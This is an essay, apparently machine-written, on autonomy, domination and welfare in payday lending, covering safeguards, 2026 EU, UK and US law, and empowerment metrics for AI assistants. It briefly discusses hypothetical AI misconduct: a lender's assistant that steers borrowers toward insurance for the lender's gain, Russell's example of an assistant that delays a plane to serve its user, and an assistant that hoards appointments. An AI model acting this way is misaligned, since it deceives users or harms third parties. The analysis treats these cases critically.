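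The best reply is that Oshana's conditions mostly concern who has power over whom, not whether an arrangement is fair. Low autonomy and injustice can each occur without the other. A murderer who gets a fair trial and sentence has very little autonomy in prison, but may suffer no injustice. A rich lawyer whose firm pays her 10% less than her male colleagues suffers an injustice, but she could leave tomorrow and is about as independent as anyone can be. Zi Lin's proposal, which Rubel and colleagues describe, supports the same distinction. Lin understands autonomy as independence from rule by others, and one can find out who rules a person without first deciding what justice requires.

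This reply works only if the conditions in Oshana's definition are factual, and some are not. She says that financial support must not carry "inappropriate conditions" or be open to "arbitrary termination". Judging which conditions are inappropriate seems to require some view about fairness, so the objection succeeds against part of her definition. An auditor can avoid most of the trouble by recording plainer facts, such as whether the lender can demand the whole loan back early, how much warning it must give, and what Ben would lose by refusing its terms.

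If the conditions for autonomy are kept factual, autonomy cannot account for everything that is wrong with Ben's loan. If there were a second lender that happened to charge 85 too, Ben could turn down either firm and borrow from the other. Neither would have power over him, but he would still be paying four times what a loan costs to make. The fee therefore needs a separate justification, which no definition of autonomy can provide.

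### Power that nobody checks

Ordinary people seem to connect unfair prices with power. In *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, Ferguson reports a study in which people across the political spectrum understood exploitation similarly, as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks power can be objectionable even when nobody uses it.

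Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, explain Pettit's view of freedom with the example of a woman whose country lets her vote only if her husband permits it. Even though he permits it and nobody interferes with her, she is not free to vote, because her vote depends on his goodwill. For Pettit, a person is free only if she can count on others not to interfere, however friendly or hostile they happen to be. A person without that assurance is dominated, as a slave is even under a kind master.

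Domination and lack of autonomy often go together, but either can occur without the other. The Russian businessmen who grew rich after the Soviet Union collapsed had exceptional power to do as they liked, and could buy football clubs and yachts. Yet they were dominated, because their safety depended on staying in favour with the government. When the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky fell out with it, he spent almost a decade in prison. A wheelchair user who can't vote because the polling station has stairs and no ramp lacks autonomy, even though nobody dominates them. Rubel and colleagues conclude that freedom requires both non-domination and an adequate degree of autonomy.

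Domination also builds up from acts that look minor one at a time. Between 2004 and 2012, police in New York City made more than 4.4 million short street stops. About 6% led to an arrest and another 6% to a summons. Black and Hispanic people made up 83% of those stopped but 52% of the population. A single stop takes a few minutes, but the stops were so frequent and often so poorly justified that many residents could go about their day only at the discretion of the police. An auditor who examined each stop separately would have missed most of what was wrong. A court later found that the city had violated people's constitutional rights.

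Elizabeth Anderson's account of relational equality broadens the concern from power to social standing. She holds that the point of equality is for people to relate as moral equals and participate fully in democratic life, which requires certain basic capabilities. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) draws on her work to criticise fairness tests that examine only the moment of decision. A college that applies the same grade and test-score standards to every applicant passes such a fairness test but still reproduces any inequality between their schools.

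Zhang, in *Affirmative Algorithms*, applies Anderson's idea to software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend before trial. Zhang argues that a fair algorithm would lower Black defendants' risk scores, because detention does more damage to Black communities in an unjust society. Many people would object to giving different scores to two defendants with the same record, and Green notes that American anti-discrimination law would generally rule out such proposals. Green prefers to reduce the inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm to people who are decided against. The lender might notice, for example, that the same late-payment penalty would be a nuisance to Ana but could make Ben lose his home.

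The main objection to Pettit is that he treats the mere possibility of interference as a loss of freedom. Almost anyone could attack a neighbour in the street, but people don't usually feel unfree because of it. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is, and a reliably kind ruler may be very unlikely to interfere. Pettit's defenders can answer that the law punishes the attacker but not the ruler. They can also point out that people who depend on someone's kindness tend to flatter them and avoid offending them, even while that person is still kind.

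### Putting welfare first

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly rejects the assumption, common to all these positions, that people's control over their own lives deserves so much protection. She argues that people predictably choose badly even by their own standards. They want to be healthy and solvent, but they underestimate risks and give too much weight to the present. Stopping them can therefore help them get what they want. Conly would ban cigarettes and limit how much debt people can run up. She accepts such measures only if they serve people's own long-term aims, work, do more good than harm, and are the most efficient way to get the result.

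Many people find this insulting. Conly replies that singling out some people as foolish would be insulting, but that everyone has these weaknesses, including lawmakers. She also thinks gentler methods, such as changing defaults, often don't go far enough. The finding that payday borrowers would pay for an incentive to stay out of debt gives her some support, since they seem to want help resisting a temptation they expect to feel.

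Conly's argument does not fit the case of unequal power, however, because paternalism corrects bad choices and Ben's problem is that his options are bad. Taking the loan is the best thing he can do, and he would be 65 worse off if a benevolent official stopped him. Conly's own conditions would rule out the ban, because it would do more harm than good.

It fits unequal information better, but not perfectly. The assistant's selective recommendations leave borrowers no better or worse off in total, so banning the insurance would not help them overall, but truthful advice would. Someone who cared only about welfare should therefore want the assistant to tell the truth, as a defender of autonomy would. The case for a ban is stronger when borrowers trust the assistant completely, because they all buy the insurance and lose money on average. If nobody can make the assistant honest or its users more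 sceptical, banning the insurance is the best remaining choice.

Paternalism also raises the problem it is supposed to solve, because whoever decides what is good for Ben will usually have more power than he does, and often more information. If rational choice cannot protect him from a lender, he may also need protection from an official or software that overrules him for his own good.

### Three cases

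Three cases make these positions easier to compare. The first is Ben's loan at 85, with every term disclosed. In the second, a patient relies on a trusted doctor who knows far more about the illness than the patient ever will. The doctor is honest and charges a reasonable fee, and the patient can refuse treatment, ask for a second opinion or complain to a regulator. In the third, Ben has knowingly handed all his money to an adviser who has always acted well. But the adviser can block any payment, Ben cannot take his money back without permission, and no court or regulator will hear a complaint.

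| Position | Ben's loan | Trusted doctor | Unaccountable adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent is enough | Allow it, even if the price is unfair | Acceptable | Acceptable, because Ben agreed |
| Autonomy is relational | Ben lacks control over his borrowing | Acceptable | Ben lacks control over his finances |
| The wrong is domination | Wrong, if the lender can set terms as it pleases | Acceptable | Wrong |
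| Welfare comes first | Allow it, unless he could get it for less | Acceptable | Acceptable while he does well |

The doctor is the most useful case for judging the claim that autonomy fails under asymmetry, because the doctor knows far more than the patient and nobody thinks anything has gone wrong. Four positions explain this differently. Wertheimer holds that a doctor who asks a reasonable fee for life-saving surgery exploits no one, even if the patient has no alternative. Rubel and colleagues think people can rely on each other's expertise and remain independent, unless the expert makes arbitrary demands or undermines their ability to act for their own reasons. A good doctor strengthens that ability. Pettit could point to the law of consent and the regulator. Conly's reason is that the patient gets better. So a large asymmetry of information is not enough to defeat autonomy, but it becomes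 dangerous when the expert's interests conflict with the other person's and nothing restrains the expert. If the doctor secretly earned a bonus for each operation, all four positions would give the patient grounds for complaint.

Nobody in this debate should want to ban Ben's loan and leave him with nothing, and all of them would be glad to see him pay less. Wertheimer would consider a lower fee fairer, and Conly could welcome the money it saved Ben. A lower fee would do less to satisfy Oshana or Pettit, because a lender that cut its fee to 30 out of generosity could raise it again next month. They would prefer that Ben had somewhere else to borrow.

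The positions differ most in the case of the adviser. Suppose the arrangement makes Ben 300 a year better off, but there is a 1% chance each year that the adviser will turn dishonest and cost him 5,000. The expected loss is 50 a year, so Ben gains 250 a year on average, and someone who cared only about welfare would advise him to carry on. Oshana would object that Ben does not run his own finances. Pettit would object even if the adviser let Ben make every decision, because Ben would still be making them only with the adviser's permission.

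Defenders of consent may also hesitate to treat Ben's agreement as sufficient. John Stuart Mill, who opposed most paternalism, would not enforce a contract in which people sold themselves into slavery, because a principle of freedom cannot require that people be free to give up their freedom. Ben's agreement is far milder, but he cannot undo it either. If he could withdraw his money whenever he liked, the consent view would be much more convincing, and Oshana's and Pettit's complaints would be much weaker.

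### Which reading fits, and what a designer should do

The sentence that began this debate, in the 2021 work on lending algorithms, concerns autonomy in rational decision-making. The next lines describe vulnerable customers as having limited autonomy, and add that customers with no other options lack the autonomy to enter into a contract, whether or not it is fair. This best fits the relational reading, in which rational choice falters and the customers need more autonomy. The fit is not exact, because the same work defines autonomy as the power to decide and does not mention social conditions there. Taken literally, the remark about contracts would also mean that nobody could validly lend to Ben, which would hurt the people it is meant to protect. It makes more sense to say that Ben has the capacity to sign a contract but too little control over its terms.

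Woodgate and Ajmeri's stronger wording, that autonomy "fails as an ethical objective", fits Conly's view better, since it suggests looking for a different goal. Neither the loan nor the insurance supports that conclusion, because more options would help Ben, better information would help insurance buyers, and equality of autonomy already requires both.

Each position requires the designer of the lender's assistant to check something different. If consent is enough, the designer has to make sure that Ben understands the terms and that nobody has pressed him to accept. A designer who thinks autonomy is relational would also ask whether Ben could have refused, and have the assistant show him any other lender likely to accept him. A designer concerned about domination would ask whether the lender can change the fee after Ben signs or read his contacts whenever it likes, and who could stop it.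 A designer who puts welfare first would find out how borrowers are doing six months later and withdraw products that leave most of them worse off.

A system can often pass all of these checks at once. They conflict when someone who has several good options, understands the risks and depends on nobody wants a loan that will probably leave them poorer. Conly might remove that option. Equality of autonomy favours keeping it available, as long as the borrower cannot fall below the minimum if the loan goes badly.

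## Choosing safeguards when consent is not enough

Safeguards have to match the problem. Disclosure and duties of loyalty deal with unequal information, while rival lenders, limits on terms and collective bargaining deal with unequal power. Ben would still have only one lender if every detail of the loan were explained to him, and borrowers would still rely on a biased assistant for insurance advice even if a second lender appeared. None of these safeguards does much for someone whose mistake years ago still keeps other lenders away, which is why Fleurbaey also defends fresh starts.

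### Telling borrowers more

Disclosure is usually the cheapest safeguard. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse tested it on payday borrowers in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011). Shops in a national US chain handed out loans in envelopes, some of which carried extra information. One version compared the loan's annual interest rate with the rates on other kinds of debt. Another compared the total dollar cost of renewing the loan for up to three months with the cost of credit card debt. Over the next four months, people who had seen the dollar totals borrowed about 11% less often than people with a plain envelope. The interest rate comparison had a weaker and less certain effect.

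Showing borrowers the total fees may help because people tend to judge each fee separately. Ana might accept a fee of 75 for one month but hesitate to pay 225 for three. Most of the borrowing continued, though, as one would expect if the customers had no cheaper credit.

Disclosure can backfire when the thing disclosed is an adviser's conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins that they had seen briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. These were the average results, to the nearest dollar:

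| What the adviser earned money for | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had added $4, so the extra $3 discount was too small. Disclosure left the advisers with more money and the guessers with less. The researchers suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt free to mislead people who had received a warning.

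A warning can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people sometimes followed advice even though the warning made them trust it less, because refusing would imply that the adviser was biased. This pressure weakened when the warning came from someone other than the adviser or when people could decide in private. Borrowers may feel less of this pressure with a chatbot, but when Salvi and colleagues tested AI booksellers, "Sponsored" labels did not make them significantly less persuasive.

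Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, expect companies to bury such declarations in terms and conditions that nobody reads. If the law forbids that, they expect warnings to become so common that people dismiss them. Brenncke (2023), in *Regulating Dark Patterns*, is more hopeful. He calls the evidence on disclosure inconclusive and cites research in which well-designed information improved complex decisions. Both views fit the experiments. A borrower who is told the total cost of a loan can act on it directly, but someone who is told of a conflict of interest still has to guess how far it has distorted the advice.

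In the insurance example, a warning could prevent a total loss of 40 among borrowers who trust the assistant completely, but it would not help those who already know the lender's selective rule. Only honest advice about whom the policy suits would give either group the available gain of 30.

### Making advisers loyal

Doctors and lawyers have a fiduciary duty to put a patient's or client's interests ahead of their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that collect people's data and invite their trust. Such a company knows a great deal about its users, who cannot easily check how it uses that knowledge. Balkin would let the company earn money from their data but not use the data against them.

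Aguirre and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems. They call a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones obvious, and have the system put users' interests first. Users or auditors should be able to inspect the system's goals, and preferably users could also adjust how it weighs price against speed or privacy. In the authors' view, the best system would learn people's values from their choices.

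That last suggestion is risky for borrowers. The payday borrowers in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues would have paid for an incentive to stay out of debt, even though someone who renews a loan every month appears to prefer renewing it. An assistant that learned only from their behaviour would help them continue a habit they wanted to break, so it would also need to ask what they wanted in the long run.

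The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that a loyal assistant could harm third parties. He imagines a man who has accidentally agreed to dine with a visiting secretary-general on the night of his anniversary dinner with his wife, so his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant would share its user's concern for other people, and that designers could set a minimum weight for others' interests and some firm ethical limits. They admit that bad people would still use loyal assistants for bad ends. In lending, an assistant might help Ben hide his other debts, and if many borrowers did this, the lender would raise its fees for honest borrowers too.

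In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with the loyalty a company's directors already owe its shareholders. They argue that if the company makes its money by exploiting users, a serious duty to those users would end the business, and a duty too weak to threaten the business would not protect them much. Khan and Pozen also fear that the comparison with doctors makes dominant companies look respectable and distracts from direct ways to reduce their power, such as competition law. Balkin later replied that directors must obey the law while serving shareholders, so a legal duty to users would take priority.

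His reply resolves the conflict between the two duties but leaves the incentive in place. If the lender earns 10 on each policy, and an honest assistant sells 30 policies per 100 borrowers instead of 60, the lender earns 300 less. The lender then has a reason to cheat in ways that are hard to detect, or to recover the money by charging people like Ben more for their loans. A duty of loyalty is therefore more likely to work if the lender does not profit from the advice.

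Regulators can remove the reward instead. At the end of 2012, Britain banned commissions on most investment advice to ordinary customers, who then had to pay advisers openly. The Treasury and the financial regulator concluded in a 2016 review that mainly wealthier people could afford professional advice. An independent AI assistant could be far cheaper than a human adviser, but someone would still have to pay for it. Even an assistant that acted only in Ben's interest would tell him to take the loan at 85 if he had no better option.

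### Giving people somewhere else to go

Suppose a rival opens and offers Ben the same loan for 30. With equal bargaining skill, his fee from the original lender falls halfway between that price and the lender's cost of 20. The table compares this with two possible legal caps on the fee:

| Situation | Ben's fee | Ben's gain over going without | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lender, no cap | 85 | 65 | 65 |
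| Cap of 60 | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Cap of 15 | No loan | 0 | 0 |
| Rival at 30, no cap | 25 | 125 | 5 |

Even if the original lender refuses to bargain, it will lose Ben if it charges him more than 30. He also depends less on its goodwill, which a cap alone would not achieve.

Many US credit unions can offer loans at about this price, called "payday alternative loans". Federal rules limit the interest to 28% a year and the application fee to $20, so borrowing $500 for one month would cost at most about $32. However, only a minority of credit unions offer these loans, and borrowers have to join the credit union first.

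It is difficult to find a lender willing to be the rival. If running the service costs 100,000 a year, a new lender that makes 10 on each loan needs 10,000 loans a year to break even. The original lender can keep most of its customers by cutting its fee to 25, so the new lender may lower everyone's costs and still go bankrupt. A public body or charity may therefore have to fund the new lender. The subsidy can be worth paying even if the new lender makes few loans, because its offer improves the terms for borrowers who stay with the original lender.

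The offer helps only people who know about it. In *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options* (2024), Simon Jäger and colleagues compared what German workers thought they could earn elsewhere with what similar workers actually earned. Workers whose pay would likely change by 10% in another job expected a change of only about 1%. If borrowers misjudge their alternatives in the same way, a cheap lender will need to reach them before they accept the expensive loan.

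### Limiting what the lender can demand

A cap of 60 would help Ben at once, without waiting for a rival. But the same cap can remove the loans of people who cost more to serve. Suppose 100 borrowers would each lose 150 without a loan. Lending costs 20 for 80 of them and 70 for the other 20, who are more likely to default. With equal bargaining skill, the results are:

| Cap | Fee for the 80 | Fee for the 20 | Total gain to borrowers |
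|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 110 | 6,000 |
| 60 | 60 | No loan | 7,200 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 7,500 |

A cap of 60 increases the total gain, but the riskier borrowers each lose the 40 they gained before. If that puts them below the minimum, equality of autonomy counts heavily against this cap. With a cap of 75, everybody gains and nobody loses a loan. Alternatively, the government could keep the cap at 60 and pay the lender a little over 10 for each of the 20 riskier loans, which would cost just over 200 in total.

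Real caps vary widely. In 2015, Britain limited interest and fees on short-term loans to 0.8% a day and total charges to the amount borrowed. On a loan of 500 for 30 days, the daily limit allows charges of up to 120, so a lender could charge 85 but not 150. The regulator concluded in 2017 that 760,000 borrowers were saving a total of £150 million a year, and that lenders had become less likely to lend to people who could not afford to repay.

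In 2021, Illinois set a much lower limit of 36% a year. On $500 for a month, that comes to $15, the same cap that leaves Ben unable to get his loan. *Effects of Illinois' 36% Interest Rate Cap on Small-Dollar Credit Availability and Financial Well-Being* (Brandon Bolen, Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Miller, 2023) found that the number of loans to borrowers with poor credit fell by 44%, while their average loan grew by 40%. A cap on the annual rate may lead lenders to prefer larger loans, because a large loan costs about as much to process as a small one. People who needed only a small sum may have had to borrow more or go without.

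A lender under a cap can also make up its losses elsewhere, for example by charging late-payment penalties or collecting data. The cap should therefore cover every charge and come with restrictions on what data the lender can require.

Some lending limits protect people from repeated borrowing rather than high prices. Allcott and colleagues estimated that these limits would benefit borrowers by helping them repay as quickly as they wanted to in the long run, while a ban or a strict limit on loan size would not benefit them. These estimates depend on the researchers' model of temptation. Limits on repeat borrowing could still harm someone who has a second emergency and no other lender.

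### Bargaining together

Forming a union of 100 borrowers like Ben would not by itself lower their fee of 85 under Nash's formula. If talks failed, the borrowers together would lose 100 times as much as one borrower, but the lender would also lose 100 times as much profit, so the formula still gives 85.

A union also helps borrowers negotiate. The lender can ignore one borrower, but it may not be able to ignore 100. If it had been demanding 150 from each of them, forcing it to bargain on equal terms would lower the fee to 85. Members can share information about what they pay and split the cost of a skilled negotiator.

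Borrowers can also create their own outside option. In 19th-century Germany, Friedrich Wilhelm Raiffeisen helped found rural cooperatives that let farmers borrow without depending on moneylenders. Forty members who each put in 250 could finance 20 loans of 500 at a time. But the members bear the risk of default, and the people who most need a loan often have no savings to contribute.

Borrowers with good alternatives have the least reason to join the borrowers' union. Ana pays 25, and if the union negotiated a common fee above 30, she would go to her credit union. The lender can also weaken the union by privately offering a few members a lower fee. And the union may have to threaten that its members will go without loans for weeks, but Ben needs his money this month.

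People who already owe money are in a different position because they can threaten not to repay. In 2015, 15 former students of Corinthian Colleges, a failed chain of for-profit colleges, announced a strike on their federal student loans with help from a group that became the Debt Collective. In 2022, the US government cancelled $5.8 billion owed by 560,000 former Corinthian students. State lawsuits over the company's deceptive advertising also contributed to the cancellation. Strikers risk damaging their credit records, which could leave them with even fewer lenders.

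### Giving people a fresh start

Suppose Ben, now 30, has only one lender because he defaulted on a loan at 22. Another lender in town would not help him if it rejected everyone with a past default. In *Freedom with forgiveness*, Fleurbaey (2005) defends giving a fresh start to people who come to think they mismanaged their resources earlier in life. He argues that being able to change one's mind is an important freedom, and he rejects the intuition that it is unfair to tax careful people to help spendthrifts who regret their choices. His chapter *Fresh starts* distinguishes regret that comes from learning from regret that comes from a real change in preferences.

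Fleurbaey uses the "equivalent initial share" to compare people who regret their choices with people who do not. Calo-Blanco (2012) explains in *Responsibility, freedom, and forgiveness in health care* that this is the smallest amount a person would have needed at the start to end up as well off as they are now, judged by their present preferences. Fleurbaey recommends using early taxes and later transfers to make the smallest share as large as possible.

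*Fresh Starts for Poor Health Choices* (Albertsen, 2015) discusses a numerical example by Vansteenkiste, Devooght and Schokkaert, who defend fresh starts in health policy. Each of 100 people has 300 to spend, half in each of two periods. Fifty spend the first 150 on healthy living, and the rest spend it on unhealthy pleasures. Half of the second group later wish they had lived healthily. By their new standards they wasted 150, so their equivalent share is only 150, while everyone else's is 300.

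A tax of 30 on each person in the first period raises 3,000, enough to give 25 people a voucher worth 120 for healthy activities. Anyone who lived unhealthily may claim one, but it has no value to people who still prefer their old habits. The equivalent share is now 270 for everyone, because careful people have lost 30 and those with regrets have gained 120.

The voucher partly answers one of two objections from Richard Arneson and Ronald Dworkin, which Calo-Blanco (2016) summarises in *Health, responsibility and taxation with a fresh start*. Arneson and Dworkin worry that people will fake regret to get money, and they think it unfair to reward people for frugality they never practised. Fleurbaey replies that a well-designed policy limits what people can gain by faking. On fairness, he points out that hardly anyone would object if fresh starts cost nothing, so the complaint must be about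 the cost to others, which every form of redistribution imposes.

But the size of the cost matters. If all 50 people who lived unhealthily came to regret it, equalising the shares would take a tax of 50 each and leave everyone with 250. Albertsen adds that a person who spent 200 unhealthily before changing their mind would have a stronger claim than one who spent 150, which seems to reward excess. People can also regret their new habits, and in his three-period example a second fresh start for the same people brings the total tax to 40 out of each person's 300. In Calo-Blanco's later model, under certain assumptions, the highest tax falls on someone who cares most about health and has nothing to regret.

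These objections are better reasons to limit fresh starts than to refuse them. US bankruptcy law, for example, lets a person clear debts under its most common procedure only once every eight years. Fleurbaey would also restrict some early choices, for instance by making people save, so that they have less to regret. A similar rule for borrowers could limit how much a first-time customer can owe. Such restrictions reduce the cost of forgiveness but take some control away from people who would never have needed to be forgiven.

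Removing old defaults from credit reports gives borrowers a fresh start without giving them money. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires credit bureaus to stop reporting defaults after seven years and bankruptcies after ten, with exceptions for reports used for some large loans and well-paid jobs. Ben's default at 22 would therefore have dropped off his credit report by the time he was 30, although the lender he failed to repay may still have its own record of it.

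Removing defaults from credit records sooner can help people a great deal. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (2018), Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman studied a change in Swedish rules and estimated that keeping a default on record for an extra year reduced employment by 3 percentage points. Employers can use credit records too, so an old debt can keep someone from getting a job that would have helped them repay it.

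This help may harm other borrowers. In 2012, Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people. Liberman and colleagues found in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018) that borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer to lenders but fell by 6.4% among people who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. The people who suddenly looked riskiest were often poor and had never defaulted, but had little credit history to prove it. Deleting each default after a fixed number of years harms them less than deleting every default at once, because a recent default predicts more about a borrower than an old one.

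### The law in December 2026

European Union law comes closest to treating autonomy as something regulators should protect. Brenncke argues that EU rules on dark patterns (website and app designs that exploit people's biases) use autonomy as the standard for which designs are wrong. The *Digital Services Act*, for example, describes them as practices that impair people's ability to make "autonomous and informed choices". EU legislators have thus responded to some unequal relationships by trying to restore autonomy rather than replace it as a goal.

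The EU's *AI Act* has banned two relevant practices since February 2025. Under Article 5, an AI system may not use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that significantly impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It also may not exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The law firm Reed Smith, in *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, notes that these bans may affect the design of AI agents.

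Ben's fee of 85 probably falls outside both bans. His economic situation makes him vulnerable, but the lender has not distorted his decision, and he is better off with the loan than without it. An assistant that waited for a financial crisis to sell people insurance that significantly harmed them would be easier to challenge.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, which dates from 2005. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) report a timetable under which it would apply in full by 2030 at the latest.

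The proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid businesses from deceiving or manipulating consumers through the design of a website or app. It would also restrict personalised prices that are likely to cause harm. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this restriction would apply only if the business knew with reasonable certainty that the customer was a child or vulnerable. The proposed test of vulnerability covers misfortunes grave enough to impair judgement. Ben can judge his poor options well, so he might get no protection from a price based on his desperation. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that vulnerability depends on a person's situation, including financial pressure. She also objects that the proposal makes users responsible for protecting themselves, because it mostly lets them switch off addictive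 features instead of requiring companies to keep those features off by default.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover AI agents that buy things for people. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* describes a rule requiring consumers to choose, when they first use an agent, whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. A duty to provide information is meant to prevent agents from becoming "double agents" that secretly serve someone else. This duty is weaker than a duty of loyalty, since an agent could disclose a conflict of interest and still act on it. The proposal would also help people avoid choices that bind them for too long. According to Busch and colleagues, a free trial would become a paid subscription only if the customer expressly agreed at the end of it, though the rule would not cover trials costing even one euro.

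EU lending law deals with power more directly. Member states were due to apply a revised directive on consumer credit from 20 November 2026. It requires them to prevent excessive charges, for example with caps, and forbids lenders to sell extras such as payment insurance through pre-ticked boxes. Lenders must tell people when automated processing has personalised an offer. Borrowers generally have 14 days to withdraw from a loan, but they must then repay it, so the right to withdraw is little use to Ben once he has paid for his car repairs.

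Britain has gone further towards requiring loyalty in finance. Since 2023, its financial regulator's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, including fair value for the price. The duty applies whether a person or an AI assistant deals with the customer, but it does not make the firm a fiduciary. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law more widely, has also issued guidance on AI agents. The law firm Cripps says in *Agentic AI and consumers* that the guidance itself is not binding, but that the authority will not accept an agent's autonomy or complexity as an excuse.

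*Digital commerce redefined*, by the law firm Linklaters, finds no US federal law specifically about AI agents. Bills to impose a duty of loyalty on online services have repeatedly failed. The *Data Care Act*, which drew on Balkin's idea, would have created duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. Senators introduced it in four successive Congresses between 2018 and 2023, but it did not pass. In 2025, Utah adopted a much narrower rule requiring mental health chatbots to identify advertisements and disclose sponsorship.

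An older US law is more useful to borrowers. Since 2010, federal law has banned "abusive" practices in consumer finance. These include taking unreasonable advantage of a person's lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on a firm to act for them. The definition covers both a lack of information and a lack of power, and Ben could at least argue that it applies to him. But its value depends on enforcement, and the federal bureau responsible cut back its work sharply in 2025, although state attorneys general can also bring cases.

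### Matching the safeguard to the problem

An auditor who finds that people are getting bad deals can work through these steps:

1. Check whether customers choose differently when someone independent gives them all the relevant facts. If many do, the system has an information problem.
2. If customers lacked a fact they could use, such as the total cost of renewing a loan, disclose it and check that their choices change. If they depended on an adviser's judgement, remove the adviser's reward for steering them or impose a duty of loyalty that outsiders can check.
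3. Check whether people without alternatives pay more than others, beyond any difference in the cost of serving them. If so, the problem is power, and the system may have it alongside an information problem.
4. Look first for another provider that would accept them. If none can arrive soon, cap the whole cost, including penalties and data, above the cost of serving the riskiest people who need the service. Support collective bargaining where customers can afford to wait.
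5. Find out whether an old default or a long contract is keeping people from better options. If so, set a date on which it stops counting, or give them a way out that they can afford.
6. Measure everyone's options, competence and independence again, including people who have lost access to the service. If Ben pays 25 less but a riskier borrower can no longer get a loan, lower the cost of serving that borrower or raise the cap.

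## Designing and testing AI that supports people's choices

Safeguards can prevent a lender's assistant from causing certain harms, but its designer must also choose its goal. One proposal is for an AI system to give people as much control as possible over what happens to them. How close this comes to equality of autonomy depends on how the system measures control and whose control it counts.

### Measuring control in bits

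In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It scores a person's control by how many distinct outcomes their actions can reliably bring about. In the simplest case, where each action's result is certain, the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. Two outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2 and eight give 3. A person scores 0 if all their actions lead to the same result. If Ben can fill in twenty loan applications but all of them would be refused, he has no empowerment over whether he gets a loan.

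An assistant can raise this score without knowing what anyone wants. But like a simple count of options, the score doesn't reflect how good the outcomes are and can count near-duplicates separately.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, base their measure on goals instead. For each goal a person might have, the AI system estimates the chance p that the person would reach it if they tried. The person's power is then:

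power = log2(sum of p² over all possible goals)

Heitzig and Potham use an exponent of 2, though others above 1 are possible. Squaring the chances favors reliability, so two certain outcomes give a sum of 2, or 1 bit, while four outcomes with a chance of one half each give a sum of 1, or 0 bits. Resolute Regina, who can manage any of four activities, has 2 bits. Weak-Willed Willy, who is certain of one activity and has a one in five chance of managing each of the others, has a sum of 1.12, or about 0.16 bits.

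Squaring the chances is less helpful to people with poor prospects. Raising a chance from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the sum, but raising one from 0.2 to 0.3 adds only 0.05. An assistant that followed this measure would often make a likely loan certain before it improved the chance of an unlikely one, and Ben may have only unlikely loans available to him.

### When one person gains and another loses

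Suppose the cheap lenders in town offer a limited number of appointments, and Ana's assistant books most of them in case she needs one. The number of ways she could arrange her finances this month rises from 8 to 32, or from 3 bits to 5. Ben finds the appointments gone, and the number of ways he could arrange his finances falls from 4 to 2, or from 2 bits to 1.

An assistant that considered only Ana's score would make the bookings. So would one that added the two scores, because the sum rises from 5 bits to 6. Adding bits treats every doubling of someone's possible outcomes as equally valuable, and Ana's double twice while Ben's halve once.

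Heitzig and Potham want a total that gives more weight to people with little power. Leaving out a further adjustment that does not affect this comparison, their formula is:

total = −(sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people)

The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the total penalises inequality, and they choose 1. When outcomes are certain, each person then adds a penalty of one divided by their number of outcomes. Ana's penalty falls from 1/8 to 1/32, but Ben's rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The table compares this with other objectives, including a minimum of 2 bits for everyone:

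| Objective | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's bits only | 3 | 5 | Better |
| Sum of bits | 5 | 6 | Better |
| Bits of the worst-off person | 2 | 1 | Worse |
| Heitzig and Potham's total, with ξ at 1 | −0.375 | −0.531 | Worse |
| People who reach the minimum | 2 | 1 | Worse |

With ξ at 1, no gain for Ana could make up for Ben's loss, because his penalty alone would exceed the original total penalty. With ξ below about 0.41, the total penalty would fall and the bookings would go ahead.

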